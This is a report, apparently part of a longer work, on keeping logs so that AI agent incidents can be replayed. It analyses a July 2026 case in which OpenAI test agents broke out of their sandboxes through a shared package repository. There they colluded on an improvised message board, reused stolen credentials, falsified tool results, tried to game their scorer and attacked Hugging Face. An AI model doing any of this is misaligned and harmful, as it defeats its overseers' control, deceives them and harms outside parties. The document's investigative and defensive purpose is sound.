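The model provider may have its own copy of the text, but an operator shouldn't rely on it. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose *zero data retention*, under which the provider normally stores nothing. If the seven-server company took two months to notice that release-old was gone, the provider would already have deleted its 30-day copy. Ezell and colleagues recommend extending the normal retention period whenever an incident needs investigation, and keeping logs longer from the start where agents handle tasks such as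 purchases or financial decisions.

### What EU law requires

The logging duties for *high-risk* AI systems in the EU's AI Act don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they were postponed by the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. For stand-alone systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because technical standards were late, and most are still unfinished, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

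The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article lists specific minimum records only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the input that produced a match. It doesn't mention prompts, tool results or snapshots.

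The provider, which supplies the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. RGPD's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* reproduces the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the one for deployers. A log that records only when an agent ran and which errors occurred could satisfy both rules without containing enough information for a replay.

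The amending regulation from the European Union left the wording of these logging duties alone, but other provisions limit their reach:

- The rules will cover a high-risk system that was already in use before they apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- For systems built into products, the European Commission may limit certain duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details.

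For the systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, the amendment also lets it order a company to keep the data and documents needed to assess compliance. Such an order could stop a company from deleting its logs during an investigation, but it couldn't recover text that nobody had saved.

An agent that clears disk space on a company's servers would probably not count as high-risk, so the seven-server company would have to decide for itself which records to keep.

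### Records that investigators can't use

The operator should save any encrypted reasoning unaltered, because the provider's service may accept it again even though the operator can't read it. With models such as Claude Fable 5.2, the operator also has to keep the account that created the reasoning, or a linked one, and run the replays from it.

Privacy law can limit which records a company keeps for replay. Full logs contain customers' messages and names, and a memory snapshot may contain passwords. Article 26 of the AI Act sets a six-month minimum for deployers to keep logs, but makes an exception where other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. A company may therefore have to delete part of a record that investigators would like to keep.

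Blacking out names is a partial solution, but an agent that finds "[REDACTED]" throughout a file may behave differently. Replacing each name with a consistent invented one changes the context less. If the investigators use the same altered context in every arm, they can still compare the arms fairly, although the deletion rate may differ from the original agent's. While they still have the original text, they can check for this by running some unedited replays with the real names and some with the invented ones.

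An operator can keep an open-weight model for as long as it likes, but once a provider withdraws a hosted model, the operator can no longer replay even a perfect log. Saving placebo runs in advance won't help much, because the removal runs need the same model. The company should find out the retirement date as soon as it discovers an incident and finish every arm before then. After that date, only the provider could run the replay. Ezell and colleagues want developers to give investigators secure access to the same model version and software, possibly on site.

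The agent may also damage the records. Seven copies told to free up disk space could easily delete old log files without meaning to hide anything, and an agent that did want to hide something could rewrite them. The program that runs the agent should therefore send each record to a separate machine as soon as it is created, and the agent's login should not have permission to change anything there. The history of the shared notes file needs the same protection because the agents can edit the file.

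A *hash chain* makes later changes detectable. Each entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone alters entry 14, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain from that point, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a place that neither the agent nor the log's administrator can change. The chain protects entries only after the software has written them, so it doesn't show that the software recorded the right thing.

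### How much space a long episode takes

English text averages about four characters per token, so a million tokens take up roughly 4 MB. Careless logging can make this much larger. Suppose the million tokens build up over 500 model calls, with 2,000 new tokens each time, and the log saves the entire context with every call. It then contains

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) ≈ 250 million tokens

or about 1 GB. Saving only what is new at each call, with a note of any text that the software removed, preserves the same information in 4 MB.

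Snapshots take far more space. The table assumes a server with 40 GB of files, programs that use 2 GB of memory, 500 steps, and a storage price of two cents per gigabyte per month. At the average rates that Dong and colleagues measured in coding tasks, each step changes about 2 MB of files and 244 MB of memory.

| What the company keeps | Space | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text, with each part saved once | 4 MB | Less than $0.01 |
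| Text, with the full context saved at every call | 1 GB | $0.02 |
| A starting copy of the files, and file changes at every step | 41 GB | $0.82 |
| A starting copy of files and memory, and all changes at every step | 165 GB | $3.30 |
| A full copy of files and memory at every step | 21 TB | $420 |

Most of the 41 GB is the starting copy. If a thousand episodes begin from the same copy, the company needs to store it only once, which leaves about 1 GB per episode. Saving a snapshot of memory at every step is harder to justify for routine work. The company could save one only before an agent reads a shared item, since investigators would most likely want to restart from those points. Ten snapshots would add at most 20 GB. These are rough figures, and an agent that processes video or rewrites a large database would need much more.

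### A minimum set for a hosted model

An operator that uses a hosted model can't record the provider's batches or hardware, so it should plan for distributional replay. It needs to keep:

1. Every request and reply in full, including the system prompt, tool definitions, settings, summaries, encrypted reasoning and the model name in the reply.
2. Every tool call with its arguments, result, and start and end times.
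3. Every version of each shared item, with its author, and a record of which agent received which version and when.
4. A starting copy of the server, the file changes at each step, and a full snapshot before each read of a shared item. If the operator's own tools use random numbers, the snapshot should include their position.
5. The version of the agent's software and of each tool.

These records should go to storage that the agents can't alter. The normal retention period should be long enough for people to notice an incident, and the operator needs a way to suspend automatic deletion as soon as someone reports one.

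The set of records is small enough to collect routinely, but it may be incomplete. To check, the operator can pick an ordinary episode each month, restore it to its halfway point and continue it without edits. If the restored files don't match the originals, or a tool fails because nobody saved its settings, the operator can fix the logging before the company needs it for an investigation.

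## Could the July 2026 message-board incident be tested by replay?

In July 2026, OpenAI had a much larger version of the seven-server problem. It was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a test program. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone in its own sandbox. But the agents all fetched software from the same internal package repository, and some found they could leave messages there.

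*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which published its own technical report in August 2026.

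Most of the attackers wanted to find out how OpenAI scored the tests. Many had tasks that no agent could complete in the required way. They had worked out how to produce valid answers without doing the tasks, but they believed a second model would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and stopped.

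### Evidence for a common cause

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Many of the agents also had the same kind of problem. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task:

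(0.93 / 0.22) / (0.07 / 0.78) ≈ 47

Some of this gap may be due to how long the agents worked. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board, and an agent that can't solve its task probably keeps working longer.

Agents also invented message boards more than once. Another board was active about five hours before the main one, and the agent that started the main board didn't know about it. Agents had used similar boards during training since May, and OpenAI had wiped one on 6 July. Some agents had also turned to Hugging Face before. In May, one looking for a missing file guessed it might be there and searched the site using someone's exposed login token.

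Training may explain some of these similarities. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and that the training process had rewarded this. Serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more frequent over one of the training runs behind the internal model. Copies of that model might therefore look for a message board without prompting from one another.

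### Evidence for contagion

The timing of the attack is the best evidence for contagion. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data, and another agent reproduced it and posted the method. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had already spent four hours or more on the board when the attack began, and found that over 90% joined in. Participation was about 20% when the first agent confirmed that its method worked, and most of the rise came the same day.

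An impossible task can explain why an agent would want to cheat, but it doesn't easily explain why hundreds of agents, some of which had been working for days, turned to the same company within hours of a particular post.

Agents also gave one another work. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Agents reused stolen credentials as well. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

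The agents' stated reasons are harder to interpret. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. By its labels, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. A post can influence an agent by showing it a new way to reach a goal it already has, so the goal that nearly all of them shared doesn't by itself show that they joined because of a common cause rather than the posts. One agent's reasoning contained both explanations: "task impossible, peers doing it."

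### What message tracing established

Wijk and colleagues learned a lot without re-running anything, by tracing messages back to the agents that wrote them and forward to the agents that read them. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more, so they concluded that their transcripts covered nearly all the agents that mattered. An earlier set of about 285 transcripts had failed the same kind of test, because it included the agents that wrote only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack.

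Tracing can also sometimes distinguish copying from independent invention. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, a second agent created one, apparently without having seen the first. The next day, another agent inspected a newly created mailbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would use "this new convention", and made its own. The first two cases seem to have had a common cause, while the third was contagion.

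The attack on Hugging Face is less clear-cut. Tracing can show that an agent read a post before it attacked, which contagion requires, but not what the agent would have done without the post. Wijk and colleagues also had a model score each message by how much it changed the reader's behaviour. The model judged this from the logs, so its scores have the weaknesses of any log reading.

### Designing the replay

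A replay could start just before an agent first reads the board. Investigators would choose agents because they read it, whether or not they later joined the attack, and continue each one several times in three arms:

- **Intact:** the agent finds the board as it was at that moment.
- **Neutral:** the agent finds the same number of entries, of the same length, about ordinary software downloads.
- **Removed:** the agent finds the package repository with no messages in it.

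The investigators would also want to know what happens when the task is solvable, but they can't swap the task at this point. The agent may already have spent hours concluding that its task is impossible, and a solvable one would contradict its history. They would have to start new runs from the beginning, half with the original task and half with a similar one that has a solution. All the runs would have the same board and budget. They should count every run, including those in which the agent never finds the board, because an agent that solves its task quickly has less reason to look around.

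These invented figures show the share of runs in which the agent attacks a stand-in for Hugging Face:

| Pattern | Intact | Neutral | Removed | New run, original task | New run, solvable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 55% |
| B | 90% | 85% | 85% | 60% | 5% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 5% |
| D | 90% | 85% | 10% | 60% | 55% |

In pattern A, the messages draw agents into the attack whatever their task, which is contagion. In pattern B, agents with impossible tasks attack Hugging Face even without the messages, so the common cause is enough. In pattern C, most attacks need both the messages and an impossible task. In pattern D, agents attack once they discover that others are present, almost regardless of what the others have written.

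Pattern C seems the most likely for agents that joined on 11 July, given how many had unsolved tasks and how suddenly they changed direction. But this is a guess from the records.

The stand-in has to be reachable in every arm. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuild reported incidents alongside a control that lacks only the suspected cause. Across 108 replications, five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. They design each control so that nothing the agent does can cause the harm, which suits their question of whether agents fall into a particular trap. The same design would fix the result of the message-board replay in advance. If an agent could reach the stand-in only with credentials from the board, removing the board would always stop the attack, even if the agent would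 have found another way in. The investigators should therefore leave some exposed credentials where a determined agent could find them, as the real agents did.

Removing the board takes away both useful information and encouragement. To separate them, a further arm could keep the credentials and technical files but present them as leftover files with no author and no requests. If agents still attacked at the full rate, the information alone would be enough. If the rate fell, the requests or the presence of other agents must also have mattered.

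Investigators could test the mistaken belief about the scorer in the same way. Agents could have picked it up from the published ExploitGym paper, which many of them read, or from one another. If agents simply submitted their answers in a replay without the posts about the scorer, one false claim on the board would have been a major cause of the attack.

### Early and late joiners

The board changed a great deal in three days. An agent that found it on the evening of 8 July saw mostly questions and requests for help, and there was no attack to join. An agent that arrived on the afternoon of 11 July found working credentials, tested methods, coordinators handing out jobs and hundreds of agents already taking part in an attack.

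Combining early and late joiners would hide differences in how removing the board affects them. Suppose that removing it cuts the attack rate from 90% to 10% among late joiners but only from 10% to 8% among early ones. With equal numbers in each group, the average falls from 50% to 9%, which matches neither group. The early agents also wrote much of what the later ones read, so their behaviour needs a separate explanation.

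For early joiners, the more useful outcome to measure is whether they try to cheat or to contact other agents. Some would probably create their own board if they found none. The investigators should count that as a result, since it would suggest that deleting the first message would not have prevented the incident.

The 533 agents that were on the board before the attack need a different starting point. Some had first read the board two days earlier, so a replay from that moment would have to run for days before the attack began. It would be better to restart these agents just before they first read a post about the Hugging Face method, and to remove only the posts about Hugging Face.

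### What the records would allow

The records are better than most companies would have. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, and a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The transcript should also contain what the agent saw when it first opened the board, because that text came back as a tool result.

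Later readings of the board are harder to reconstruct. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. Where clock readings were scarce, an estimate could be hours out. Agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours, or between six and seven a minute, so a five-minute error could add or remove about 33 messages.

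Most transcripts were also missing small parts, some because an agent's container had reset. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, and one agent was puzzled by messages it didn't remember sending. Investigators who overlooked a reset would give the replayed agent memories that the original had lost. Over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, so a recorded result may not be what the command produced.

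Neither report mentions snapshots of the agents' sandboxes. Investigators could rebuild a sandbox by repeating the recorded commands, but many of those commands contacted outside systems, and some attacked them. For these commands, investigators would need recorded or simulated replies.

A replayed agent may also ask a new question, to which the recorded board contains no reply. To handle this, the investigators could stop each run after a fixed number of steps, or let a small group of agents share a private copy of the board. Stopping early would also save money, since many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens.

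The main obstacle is that the model is unavailable. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model and restricted access to it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

### Has anyone re-run the agents?

Neither report describes resuming an agent from one of these transcripts, with or without the board. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 of computing credits on having GPT-5.6 Sol read and classify the records.

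OpenAI ran two experiments that come close to a replay, although neither changed what an agent read on the board. For the first, it built a new evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests that the test set-up contributed to the incident, which makes it another possible common cause. For the second, OpenAI gave recorded actions from the incident to an automatic reviewer, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

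Outside researchers have rebuilt parts of the incident with other models. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, split the incident into four steps and ran 64 trials of each, with a program playing the other agents. In the first step, an agent had an impossible task and no notes from other agents. In all 64 trials of this step, one model, GLM 5.2, tried to misuse the package repository to reach the internet. This supports a common cause for the earliest stage of the incident.

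The second step was asking other agents for help. This was rare, and the rate depended strongly on which notes the researchers had placed in the repository. They didn't know which notes the real agents had seen, and they consider this the most likely flaw in their reconstruction. OpenAI's records could help fill that gap.

Some of their agents also broke into the sandbox service, read the scoring program and posted requests for help because they thought this would raise their scores. Slocum and colleagues excluded those runs. In a replay with several arms, such exclusions could distort the comparison if agents broke in more often in one arm than another.

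### Can another model stand in for the original?

Models differ too much for investigators to assume that a substitute would behave like the original. Even two versions of GLM differed widely in the third step of the reconstruction by Slocum and colleagues, with GLM 5.2 reasoning about other agents in 2% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 92%. Requests for help also became much more common when the researchers added a single instruction telling the agents that they had been trained to collaborate. OpenAI had actually trained its internal model to work with other agents, so a replay using a substitute without that training would probably understate the board's influence.

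Substituting a better-behaved model could be even more misleading. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test, based on the incident, that gives agents difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If Astra also never attacked in any arm of the replay, the message board would appear to make no difference.

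GPT-5.6 Sol is the best available substitute because it took part in the incident. The search that produced most of the transcripts found 122 from Sol agents, and 5% of the 700 attackers would be about 35 agents. For these agents, Sol would be the original model, provided that OpenAI still has the same version and runs it with the original settings. The public service wouldn't be suitable because it has safeguards that the agents in the incident ran without. Those safeguards prevented Slocum and colleagues from using it for their last two steps. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a version with the cybersecurity filters turned off, so it could do the same for a replay.

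| Question | Could GPT-5.6 Sol answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the board draw the Sol agents into the attack? | Yes, by continuing their own transcripts |
| Can a board like this one draw in a capable agent? | Yes |
| Which posts had the most influence? | For the Sol agents only |
| Would the internal model's agents have attacked without the board? | No, this needs the internal model |
| Did training make that model more inclined to use improvised channels? | No, this needs versions of the internal model from different stages of training |

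The Sol replays would be a sensible place to start. They would test the restored sandboxes and the stand-in for Hugging Face, and they might show whether credentials or requests had more effect. But a result from about 35 agents on one model would be weak evidence about the other 665.

OpenAI could still run the original model, because it moved the weights to restricted storage and has not reported deleting them. A replay would mean restarting a model that had already broken out of one sandbox and placing it in conditions designed to make it try again. OpenAI can reduce the risk with a sealed network and close monitoring, but it may reasonably decide that the answer isn't worth the remaining risk. Its planned remedies already cover both explanations. It is cutting off routes between sandboxes and the internet, and training its models to cheat less and be warier of messages from unverified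 sources.
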